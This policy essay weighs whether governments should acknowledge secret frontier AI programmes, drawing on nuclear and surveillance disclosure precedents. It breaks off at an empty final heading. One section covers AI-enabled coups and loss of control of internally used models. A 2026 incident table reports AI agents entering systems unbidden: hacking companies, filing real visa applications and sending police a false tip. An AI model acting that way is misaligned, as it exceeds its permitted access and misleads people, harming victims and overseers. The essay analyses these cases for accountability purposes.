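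The Soviet Union also hid a very large programme. It ran its biological weapons work in closed cities that most maps left out and ordinary citizens could not enter. The laboratories needed less electricity than a modern data centre, but the case is a reason not to assume that size alone will expose a secret.

A government training a model at a large new site should probably assume that its main rival will suspect the programme within a year or two. If it uses existing commercial data centres, the secret may last longer. In either case, outsiders would struggle to measure how well the model performs, which is the information most likely to change their behaviour.

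### From acknowledgement to a verified agreement

Two governments can't openly limit programmes that neither admits to having. They would first have to say what exists, at least to each other, and then give inspectors some way to check it. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

The first arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites that Washington had not yet acknowledged to check compliance, but both sides openly discussed the missiles that the treaties limited. An agreement on AI could likewise leave out how each side gathers intelligence, but it would have to identify the programmes it covers.

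A government can tell a rival things that it does not tell the public. In 1978 American diplomats told Moscow about the satellite announcement before Carter made it. A government could go further and give a rival confidential details of its AI programme. This might reassure the rival with less risk of a public reaction, but voters would then know less about the programme than a foreign government did.

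In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a bargain in which the leading country shares some technical discoveries and the lagging one agrees not to pursue a particular kind of technology. In their model, when the prize for winning is high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries falls within a certain range. The countries would therefore need to know something about each other's capabilities to tell whether a bargain was possible.

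Talks between the United States and China had not come close to this by late 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. At a summit in Washington in September, the leaders set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" and named the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

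Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange ideas about testing advanced models before their release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). This could help with commercial models, but it could completely miss a secret government model, which might never be released.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not start major military operations unless a human is involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported no way to check whether either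 country kept to this. Such a promise is easy to make because leaders don't have to acknowledge any particular system, but that also makes it hard to verify.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, but that the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported his remarks and those of Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the September announcement had left this threshold open, along with what information each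 side would share. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders still had to settle the details.

The incident channel would be hardest to use for an unacknowledged programme. Suppose an American government model escaped from a secret laboratory and shut down a Chinese hospital. Officials could warn Beijing and reveal the programme in the middle of a crisis, or say nothing and leave Chinese leaders to guess whether the attack was deliberate. If Washington had already acknowledged the programme, the warning would not also reveal its existence.

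## Would acknowledgement make a frontier AI programme safer and more accountable at home?

Citizens depend much more than foreign intelligence services on an official announcement of a frontier AI programme, because those services may discover it with spies or satellites. An announcement could help citizens if it let outsiders find mistakes or made the programme's managers more careful. It could also help thieves, or reassure people who should be worried.

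### What the public record shows

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* explains that the commission wanted to give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding. The plan therefore resembled the Manhattan Project more in ambition than in secrecy. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind the proposal "threadbare". Congress does not appear to have created the programme.

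In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to train AI models on the government's scientific data and use them in research. The government acknowledged it from the start, and an executive at one of its contractors discussed it on a podcast, ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*. But a model that is very good at chemistry or physics isn't necessarily a frontier model.

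The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It directs them to adapt commercial and open-source AI and to share what they have, including non-commercial models, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. Non-commercial models could include ones the government has built itself, but this wording doesn't confirm that any exist. The memorandum also requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the agencies rely on. Building their own model would give the agencies that assurance, so they have a motive to build one, but this doesn't show that they have.

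The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a policy task force, though its name suggests a secret weapons project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a body that coordinates federal policy and "will not function as an AI research laboratory". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, including "model control and accountability", and discussed no new laws or rules.

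Officials and executives have also talked about a larger role for the state. In June Trump said his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). In March OpenAI's Sam Altman said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

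No American official appears to have publicly confirmed or denied a secret programme to build frontier models, and nobody outside the government has established that one exists. Officials would probably say nothing whether or not one exists, so their silence is not evidence either way.

### Can outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss?

People who build a system tend to test it for the failures they have thought of. OpenAI's tests did not catch that a version of its GPT-4o model flattered users excessively, and Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* suggests that outside experts might have caught it. That suggestion is a guess, but the public had a chance to notice the problem once the model was released. A secret model with a few hundred users would get much less of this accidental testing.

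An acknowledged programme can recruit reviewers openly and from a wider range of backgrounds. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of noticing a serious flaw, five reviewers have a 67% chance of catching it and ten have an 89% chance. But if the five extra reviewers trained at the same laboratory as the first five, they may all miss the same flaw.

The government can get outside advice on a programme without acknowledging it. Since 1960 the government has consulted JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, on classified projects. A similar group could examine a secret AI model. But officials would choose the reviewers, and a reviewer with doubts could not discuss them with a colleague who lacked clearance. If officials disliked the group's report, they could shelve it, and scientists outside the group would not know to ask for it.

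An acknowledged programme can escape review too. The federal office that tests commercial models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is public but has stopped publishing its research. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear this could soften its findings, while others think it could bring the office more money and attention. A public programme that builds its own models could easily stop publishing too.

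Acknowledgement therefore makes good outside review easier to arrange, but the benefit depends on reviewers getting access to the model and permission to publish at least some of what they find.

### Where staff can report a danger

Suppose an engineer on a secret programme believes that her managers have hidden a failed safety test. If she tells a journalist, she may go to prison. American law lets intelligence employees instead take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and, through that office, to the congressional intelligence committees.

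That route works without public acknowledgement, provided the people an employee reports to have access to the programme, which they may not. For about the first ten months of the NSA's warrantless surveillance, the agency's inspector general was not cleared for the programme, so an employee who went to him would have had to reveal it to someone without clearance. The government could avoid this by briefing the inspector general and the committees on the first day, without telling the public anything.

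Public acknowledgement would still help the engineer. She could legally mention the programme to a lawyer and ask which office handles complaints about it. If the inspector general ignored her, she could resign and say publicly that she had safety concerns, and legislators would know which programme to ask about. Managers who knew she could do this would have more reason to take her complaint seriously.

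Whistleblowers can also be wrong, and someone who sees only part of a large project may mistake a harmless decision for a dangerous one. This is a reason to have a competent office investigate complaints, but it doesn't favour secrecy, because an investigator who can consult widely is more likely to recognise a false alarm.

### Secret control by a few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that AI could let a small group seize power. A coup has normally needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do these people's work, the plotters would need far fewer of them.

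Suppose each person needed for a plot has a 30% chance of refusing. If the plot needs 20 people, the chance that nobody refuses is less than 0.1%. If AI reduces the number to three, the chance is about 34%.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves rather than to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that other people trusted. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. A secret government programme fits the third description best, because hardly anyone outside it would know what the group could do.

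*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, examines companies that use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. A company could use one model to speed up research on the next, and the gap between its private and public systems could grow before outsiders noticed. The report considers whether people could abuse this advantage or lose control of the models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) also describes a company's incentive not to sell competitors a model that speeds up research. A government programme would have even less reason to release its model, because it has no customers.

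These arguments rest on strong assumptions. The AI would have to do the work of soldiers and officials reliably, and the group would have to keep it from everyone else for long enough to act. A model could write excellent software and still be unable to replace soldiers. Staff might also notice what the leaders were doing with the AI.

Acknowledging a frontier AI programme doesn't take control of it away from anyone. A president could announce one and still give access only to loyal officials. Sharing access among several institutions, keeping logs that users can't alter and training models to refuse illegal orders would protect more directly against abuse, and the government could do all three in secret. However, a group that intended to abuse its model would be the least likely to adopt these safeguards voluntarily, and outsiders can't insist on them for a programme they haven't heard of.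 This is the most persuasive argument for telling the public if the AI is very capable, but it is nearly irrelevant if the AI is not.

### Consent to the risk

If a government trains a model that could break into the computer systems of hospitals or power companies, an experiment that goes wrong may harm patients and customers who never agreed to it. They can hardly consent to a programme they don't know about.

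Citizens elect representatives to decide which weapons their government builds, because no country could run a defence ministry by asking voters to approve each one. A defender of secrecy can argue that briefing a few legislators is enough, though the argument is stronger if voters know that the legislators are making such decisions. The Super Intelligence Force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If the government had a secret frontier programme, these groups would be giving their views on AI without knowing about a programme that might matter a great deal to them.

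Knowing that a programme exists is not enough for informed consent. In August 1945 the US government acknowledged that the Hanford plant in Washington state made plutonium for the Manhattan Project. In December 1949 the plant deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment, and people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, and an AI model doesn't spread harm through the air as Hanford did. Hanford is useful here only because it shows that a government can acknowledge a programme and still tell the people at risk very little. To give meaningful consent, they would need to know what kinds of accident were possible and whether any had happened.

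### Spies and thieves

Opponents of acknowledgement worry that it would attract espionage. In October 2026 prosecutors and OpenAI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on allegations that he had hidden a recording device in an office. According to the complaint, staff used the office for highly confidential meetings, some of them about dealings with governments. Clayton said the case showed how far people would go to catch up with the United States (Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). The allegations may not be proved, and OpenAI could not have avoided the risk by hiding its existence.

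Companies were fairly exposed even before this. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models. In July 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump had set up to cut federal spending, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. As AI Frontiers notes, the research organisation RAND has proposed five security levels for AI companies, ranging from protection against amateur hackers to protection against the most capable governments. Google said its Gemini 2.5 model met the second-lowest level.

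If a government confirmed that it had a better model than any company's, thieves would have a reason to look for it. But it would help them much more to know where the model was, who worked on it or which suppliers had access, and the confirmation alone would not reveal those details. Secrecy also didn't keep spies out of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union before the American public had heard of it.

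Confirming only that the programme exists therefore carries some risk of theft, mostly by countries and criminals that had not already suspected its existence. The government can reduce the risk by guarding the model well, which it would have to do anyway.

### Pressure to hurry

Politicians could treat an acknowledged programme as a national contest and demand quick results. Clayton has already said that the "risk of not being first is high", as AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported. A president who had promised voters the world's best AI would find it hard to announce a six-month delay for safety tests.

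The executive order on reviewing commercial models shows how such pressure can work. On 21 May 2026 Trump was going to sign a version that allowed 90 days for review. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks telephoned to argue that the order would slow American companies in their competition with China. The version he signed twelve days later allowed up to 30 days. The three men objected because they knew about the policy and had something to lose from it. But they did so in private calls, and executives could do the same over a classified programme that paid their companies.

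Publicity can also create pressure to slow down. AFP reported in October that voters were pressing lawmakers to curb AI or slow its development, partly because they feared losing their jobs. If the government confirmed a frontier programme, some of those voters would want it stopped. Officials inside a secret programme would hear mainly from colleagues who wanted it to succeed.

It is therefore unclear whether confirmation alone would make the programme safer or less safe. A published deadline is more likely to make people hurry, because missing it would be embarrassing. The government could confirm the programme without promising a completion date. Boasting could also start a race with a foreign rival, which is a separate reason to avoid it.

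### Exposing the staff

Foreign agents might threaten or recruit the programme's researchers, or trick them into opening a harmful file, and angry citizens might harass them. These risks are serious but come mainly from releasing names. The government can confirm a programme without saying who works there, as the National Reconnaissance Office did in 1992 when it told most of its staff to keep hiding who employed them.

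Denying a programme doesn't protect its staff either. Iran denied having a nuclear weapons programme, but foreign governments linked the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh to secret work on Iranian nuclear weapons. In 2018 Israel's prime minister named him in public, citing documents that Israeli spies had stolen from Tehran. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020.

Researchers who suddenly go quiet can give away a secret programme, and confirming it would make it somewhat easier to guess which of them had joined. But AI is a small enough field that some names will probably become public whichever policy officials choose.

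### When officials release only good news

Officials who acknowledge a programme but announce only its successes could give the public false confidence, just as selective leaks about a secret programme could. If they said that a model had passed five safety tests, the public would not know how many others it had failed.

This harm comes from releasing selected details, not from confirming that the programme exists. But officials who have confirmed a programme will soon be asked whether it is safe, and they will be tempted to give a reassuring answer. They could avoid the problem by refusing to discuss results at all, or by promising in advance to publish the outcome of certain tests. The American road safety agency set a precedent by crashing cars in public tests and sharing the data. An AI programme could at least publish how many tests a model took and how many it failed, without describing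 the tests.

Silence can also create false confidence. People who don't know about a secret programme may assume that commercial models are the most capable in existence, and that any rules for companies cover the main dangers.

### What the 2026 incidents suggest

In 2026, several companies' AI agents reached external systems that nobody had told them to enter. The companies and their work on frontier models were publicly known, so how quickly people learned of the incidents gives some idea of what acknowledgement can and can't do.

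| Incident | Timing | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems, including a Medicare statistics portal | June; OpenAI learned of it in August | OpenAI told the government in mid-September |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies | During an outside laboratory's test | Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked |
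| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | Anthropic told the government, and disclosed it publicly in October |
| An Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide | July; Anthropic detected it in late September | Anthropic told the police in early October |

According to OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The victim had told the public four days earlier. In the Australian case, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent its warning to a general public inbox and later apologised for the delay. The agent had entered the systems about three months before the government heard. The effects on privacy were apparently minor, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

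The visa applications and the false tip give more reason to doubt that victims will raise the alarm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to practise on a copy of a State Department form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department said its systems had not been compromised, so there was no break-in to notice. The Philadelphia police received the tip but could not see that an AI model had invented it.

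Legal duties did little to get these incidents disclosed. No federal law clearly requires an American company to report such an escape. California requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But state officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI Office, which judged its disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

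The American government became stricter in October, at least in its language. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force told companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael began designing a system for reporting incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary guidance that three agencies published on 16 October. The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for a case in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, does something significant that breaks the limits its operator set. The agencies invite companies to report both control incidents and near misses.

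Almost none of this would bind a secret government programme. States generally cannot regulate federal agencies without permission from Congress, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. The October guidance is voluntary. The NSA helped write it and is one of the agencies that would receive the reports, so if the NSA ran the programme, it would be reporting to itself. The general rules on secret programmes might require the programme's managers to tell a congressional committee, but the rules for AI companies would not require them to tell the victim.

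They might want to tell the victim anyway. If a secret model had sent the false tip in Philadelphia, the FBI could have warned the police to ignore it without saying where it came from. That would have protected the investigation and the secret, but neither the police nor an independent expert could have asked why the model did it and whether it might happen again.

Secrecy could make the programme's internal reports more candid. Hoefer points out that an honest account of a failure is useful to anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company that wrote it. Engineers on a secret programme would have less to fear from lawsuits, because hardly anyone could read their reports. But secrecy would also keep developers elsewhere from learning from the failure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a report and let outside investigators examine what had happened. GovAI thinks these investigations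 produced concrete lessons, though their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

The companies' delays show that being publicly known does not make an organisation prompt or open. Some of the delays came from slow detection, which acknowledgement would not fix. But Google disclosed Gemini's attacks because a reporter knew which company to ask, and European officials could investigate OpenAI because it had admitted the agents were its own. If the agents had belonged to an unacknowledged programme, Hugging Face would still have found the break-in, but it might have spent months blaming a foreign government or a criminal gang.

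## How much to acknowledge: rules for partial disclosure

A government that acknowledges a frontier AI programme still has to decide how much to say about it. If officials decide case by case, they can release what flatters them and withhold the rest. The most useful precedents are therefore those where a partial acknowledgement became a rule.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a book-length history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. In his preface, Smyth wrote that citizens could decide national policy wisely only if they were informed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the book to limit leaks. In his foreword, he told readers that it contained everything they could safely know, and that anyone who disclosed more risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.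 About 500,000 people had worked on the bomb, and Groves expected constant leaks unless they knew exactly what they could disclose (Wellerstein, *The Smyth Report*, 2017).

Smyth followed written criteria for what he could disclose. A fact had to help readers understand the project or help scientists in their work. It also had to be something that competent scientists already knew or could work out, that had no real bearing on making bombs, or that fifteen scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover within a year.

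Basic nuclear physics met these criteria. Smyth had to leave out the implosion method used in the Nagasaki bomb, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. According to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012), the Hanford plutonium plant used a fifth of the project's resources but got two paragraphs in Smyth's report. Groves did ask for the report to name more scientists, because he feared that those who felt cheated of credit would give away secrets while claiming it.

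The book's remaining statements were true, but these cuts misled the public for decades by giving the impression that physicists had built the bomb almost alone. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book "brilliantly misleading". Wellerstein's less sinister explanation is that physics was the easiest part to declassify and that physicists, who dominated the project's leadership, naturally thought their own work mattered most.

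British officials and some Americans feared that the report would help the Soviet Union. The Soviets published a Russian translation in January 1946, printed about 30,000 copies and consulted it when they ran into problems. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. American censors drew attention to this secret by cutting the sentence from the second edition, because the Soviet translators compared the two editions and printed it anyway.

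Nobody knows how much time the report saved the Soviets. Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, argued in 1962 that neither his book nor the spies had mattered much compared with the certainty that a bomb could work. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had quickly built a hydrogen bomb without any official American information. Smyth was defending his own book. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, thought its details were invaluable because they showed which approaches could succeed, but he still thought the Americans were right to publish. Smyth credited the report with enabling the public debate that put atomic energy under civilian control.

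### Intelligence budget totals

The United States kept its total intelligence budget secret for most of the Cold War and the 1990s. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, released the totals for 1997 and 1998 but withheld the 1999 total, arguing that foreign governments could learn from changes between years. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended publication, and Congress made it compulsory in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence must now announce the total within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year.

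ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) puts the budget at $73.3 billion and rules out any further disclosure of classified budget information. There appears to be no public evidence that a rival has ever identified a programme from these totals. Voters don't learn much from them either. The administration requested $81.9 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the same for fiscal 2027, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The agencies could have moved billions from satellites to AI between those two requests without changing the total.

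### Nuclear stockpile figures

No law requires the United States to publish the size of its nuclear stockpile, and presidents have repeatedly changed their minds about whether to do so. In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the country had 5,113 warheads as of September 2009, hoping to encourage other countries to support limits on nuclear weapons. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that the figure excluded several thousand retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

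The number can hardly have surprised foreign intelligence services. Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that it was only 87 warheads away from an estimate he and his colleagues had made from public sources. Opponents of disclosure argued that the United States should not publish figures while its adversaries kept theirs secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*, Britain and France released more about their arsenals afterwards, but Russia and China did not.

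| Date of stockpile | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Released 3,822 in March 2018 |
| September 2018 | Refused a request in April 2019 |
| September 2020 | Refused at first, then released 3,750 in October 2021 under a new president |
| September 2021 and 2022 | Refused requests in 2023 |
| September 2023 | Released 3,748 in 2024 |

The refusals embarrassed American diplomats. On 6 June 2023 officials turned down a request for the 2022 stockpile figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* recounts that an American ambassador, speaking the same day at an international session on nuclear transparency, could offer only the 2020 figure. The government appears not to have published a new total since 2024. At the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States could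 say it had been open about its stockpile only "as recently as September 2023".

Britain, by contrast, became more secretive in 2021. In a single review, ministers raised the limit on the country's warheads from a planned 180 to 260 and stopped publishing how many warheads and missiles were operational or deployed. They argued that ambiguity would complicate a potential attacker's calculations, but the secrecy also made it harder for British voters to see how much of the new limit the government was using. France announced in early 2026 that it would also stop publishing figures for its arsenal, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*.

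### Britain's avowals of 2015

The British use the word "avowal" for the first official admission of a secret power, and their government made three about surveillance in 2015. In February the Home Office published a draft code of practice for hacking into computers and phones, which it calls equipment interference. In March the Intelligence and Security Committee revealed that the agencies held bulk personal datasets, large files of information mostly about people of no intelligence interest. In November Theresa May, then home secretary, told Parliament that the agencies had used a 1984 telecommunications law to collect records of phone and internet use in bulk. The government published rules for handling the data but kept the targets, the techniques and the names of the companies secret.

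Officials had long warned that admitting to such methods would help targets avoid them. Nobody has shown publicly how many targets did so, and Edward Snowden's leaks had already revealed much of what the government later acknowledged.

Avowal had a much clearer effect in court. In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that both kinds of bulk collection broke European human rights law until the government avowed them, but complied with it afterwards. That law requires the public to be able to find out roughly what rules govern an intrusion into their privacy. GCHQ had therefore been collecting communications data unlawfully from 1998 until the government acknowledged it. But avowal helped the government keep the powers, and Parliament wrote them into a new law in November 2016. The lawsuits continued, and in 2020 the European Union's highest court ruled against indiscriminate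 collection.

### A hypothetical programme, layer by layer

Suppose an American defence agency has 1,500 staff, spends $5 billion a year, and has trained its own frontier model, which is especially good at finding flaws in software.

| Layer | Benefit of disclosure | Main harm | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Outsiders can ask about the programme, and staff can get advice | A rival that doubted it may start its own | Satellite reconnaissance, 1978 |
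| Legal basis | Courts and legislators can test it | Lawsuits, and hints about the model's purpose | British avowals, 2015 |
| Responsible official | People know whom to question | Threats and approaches by spies | National Reconnaissance Office, 1992 |
| Budget total | Voters can weigh it against other spending | A rival can estimate computing power | Intelligence budget |
| Safety standards | Experts can spot missing precautions | Attackers learn which precautions to get around | Public rules on agencies' AI, 2024 |
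| Incident reports | Victims and other developers can protect themselves | Attackers learn of weaknesses not yet fixed | Opinions of the US surveillance court |
| Performance | Corrects false beliefs about who is ahead | May reveal a narrow lead | Nuclear stockpile totals |
| Weights and methods | Outsiders can check the model thoroughly | A rival can copy it | What Smyth left out |
| Operational use | Voters can judge the consequences | Targets can adapt | Corona satellite pictures, 1995 |

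Once the government decides to confirm that the programme exists, the legal basis is the least risky detail to add. A legal opinion need not describe a model to explain why an agency may train it on intercepted messages. Just Security argued that agencies should be able to publish general rules and legal analysis even for classified systems. Naming the responsible official also carries little risk if that person is the head of the agency, whose name is already public.

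Disclosing the budget is riskier than the intelligence precedent suggests, because the $73.3 billion intelligence figure covers many agencies and the AI figure would cover one programme. If a rival guessed that 60% of the $5 billion went on computing and that an advanced chip cost $15,000 a year to own and run, it would conclude that the programme had about 200,000 chips. If the government disclosed only a range of $2 billion to $10 billion, the rival's estimate would range from 80,000 to 400,000 chips, and voters could still see roughly how large the programme was.

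Safety standards can be public if they describe duties rather than test questions. For example, the agency could publish rules that two people must approve any connection between the model and the internet, and that an outside team must test each new version. Such rules would help an attacker much less than the tests themselves.

US surveillance provides a precedent for publishing incident reports about secret programmes. The published opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court often describe how agencies broke the rules, and the director of national intelligence publishes yearly statistics on surveillance. An AI programme could likewise publish the number of incidents each year by severity, and describe each one once engineers had fixed the weakness. It should immediately warn anyone harmed.

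The nuclear precedent is weakest for disclosing performance. Honest officials who count warheads by the same rules will get the same total, but a model's score depends on which test they choose. A precise score could also encourage a rival that was just behind. The agency could withhold scores for hacking or planning and publish results from safety tests it had named before training began.

Following Smyth's example of fifteen scientists, an agency could release a method if a small university team could probably find it within a year. But this rule doesn't account for Goldschmidt's point about the value of knowing which approaches work. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to train a better model, only one works, and a rival needs three months to try each. Trying them one at a time, the rival would take 16.5 months on average to find the right one, compared with three months if it already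 knew which had worked. The agency should therefore be more cautious than Smyth was about naming the approaches that worked, even in general terms.

A government should normally keep particular operations secret for as long as targets could use the information to adapt. It could say sooner whether it allows an AI model to choose targets or carry out cyberattacks without human approval, since that is a rule rather than an operation.

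### Public reports with classified annexes

The simplest design is a yearly public report with a classified annex for cleared legislators. Officials can give details in the annex, and the public at least learns that the annex exists.

The obvious failure is that officials put everything of interest in the annex. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (July 2026) described an extreme case. Congress had ordered a study of how plutonium ages in nuclear weapons, a subject officials often raise to justify making new weapon cores. When the group requested the unclassified summary, the National Nuclear Security Administration blacked out all of it.

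Klein recommends replacing blacked-out text with bracketed descriptions, which offer some protection. He wants the court, committee or watchdog that wrote the report to write them too, while the agency checks only that they reveal nothing classified. In American criminal courts, a summary that the government substitutes for secret evidence must leave the defendant substantially as able to mount a defence as the evidence itself would. Congress could set a similar standard for AI reports by having cleared reviewers confirm that a reader of the public version would reach the same broad conclusion about safety as a reader of the annex.

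### Delayed release

Delay lets officials write a full account now and release it when it can do less harm. Besides Smyth's book, the Manhattan Project produced a 35-volume classified history, most of which the government released in the 1960s and 1970s. When officials released warhead totals at all, the figures were usually six months to about a year old.

How long to delay disclosure depends on the layer of information. Suppose a performance figure loses half its value to a rival every six months. After two years it would have about 6% of its original value, and publishing it would do little harm. But a two-year delay would make an incident report useless to a hospital whose computers had the same weakness. The usual 25-year wait for a review is too long for either purpose, because hardly anyone responsible would still be in office.

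Officials can also keep extending a delay or fail to review the records. A better rule would release the records automatically unless a named official signed a public extension. That official would have to defend the decision, though extensions with vague reasons might become routine.

### Certification by cleared outsiders

Cleared outsiders could examine the programme and publish only their conclusion. Britain tried something like this in 2016, after the avowals. David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed the country's terrorism laws, led a small cleared team that studied secret cases in which the agencies had used their bulk powers. He found the operational case proven for three powers and promising but unproven for a fourth, bulk hacking, and this reservation made his approval of the other three more credible.

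A certificate is stronger evidence of compliance when reviewers catch more violations. Suppose the public thinks there is an 80% chance that a programme follows its safety rules, and reviewers always certify it when it does. If they catch 60% of violations, a certificate raises the public's estimate to about 91%. If they catch only 20%, the estimate rises to about 83%.

Officials can weaken the review by choosing friendly reviewers or limiting what reviewers see. They can also withhold a bad result, unless the law sets a date for publishing the certificate so that people notice when it doesn't appear. Reviewers themselves should have the power to publish a refusal to certify, and to say whether they saw everything they asked for.

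### Automatic triggers

Congress could also require the government to acknowledge any AI programme that spends more than a set amount or builds a model above a set level of capability. This would stop officials from choosing a flattering moment to reveal such a programme.

A spending limit is easy to check but easy to avoid. If the limit were $1 billion a year, an agency could run three linked projects at $400 million each. The limit would also become outdated as training got cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given capability halved every year, a model that once cost $1 billion would cost $125 million three years later. A capability limit would not have this problem, but the agency would run the tests and could postpone them. Using both limits and counting related projects together would make them harder to avoid.

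If a trigger works, rivals can also infer from the government's silence that no American programme has crossed the limit, and they learn from an announcement that one has. The government could hide the exact timing by making all such announcements on one day each year, but it could not hide that a programme had crossed the limit. A secret exemption would restore the uncertainty and defeat the purpose of the law. A trigger therefore makes most sense at a level where rivals would probably detect the programme anyway.

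### When a later government changes its mind

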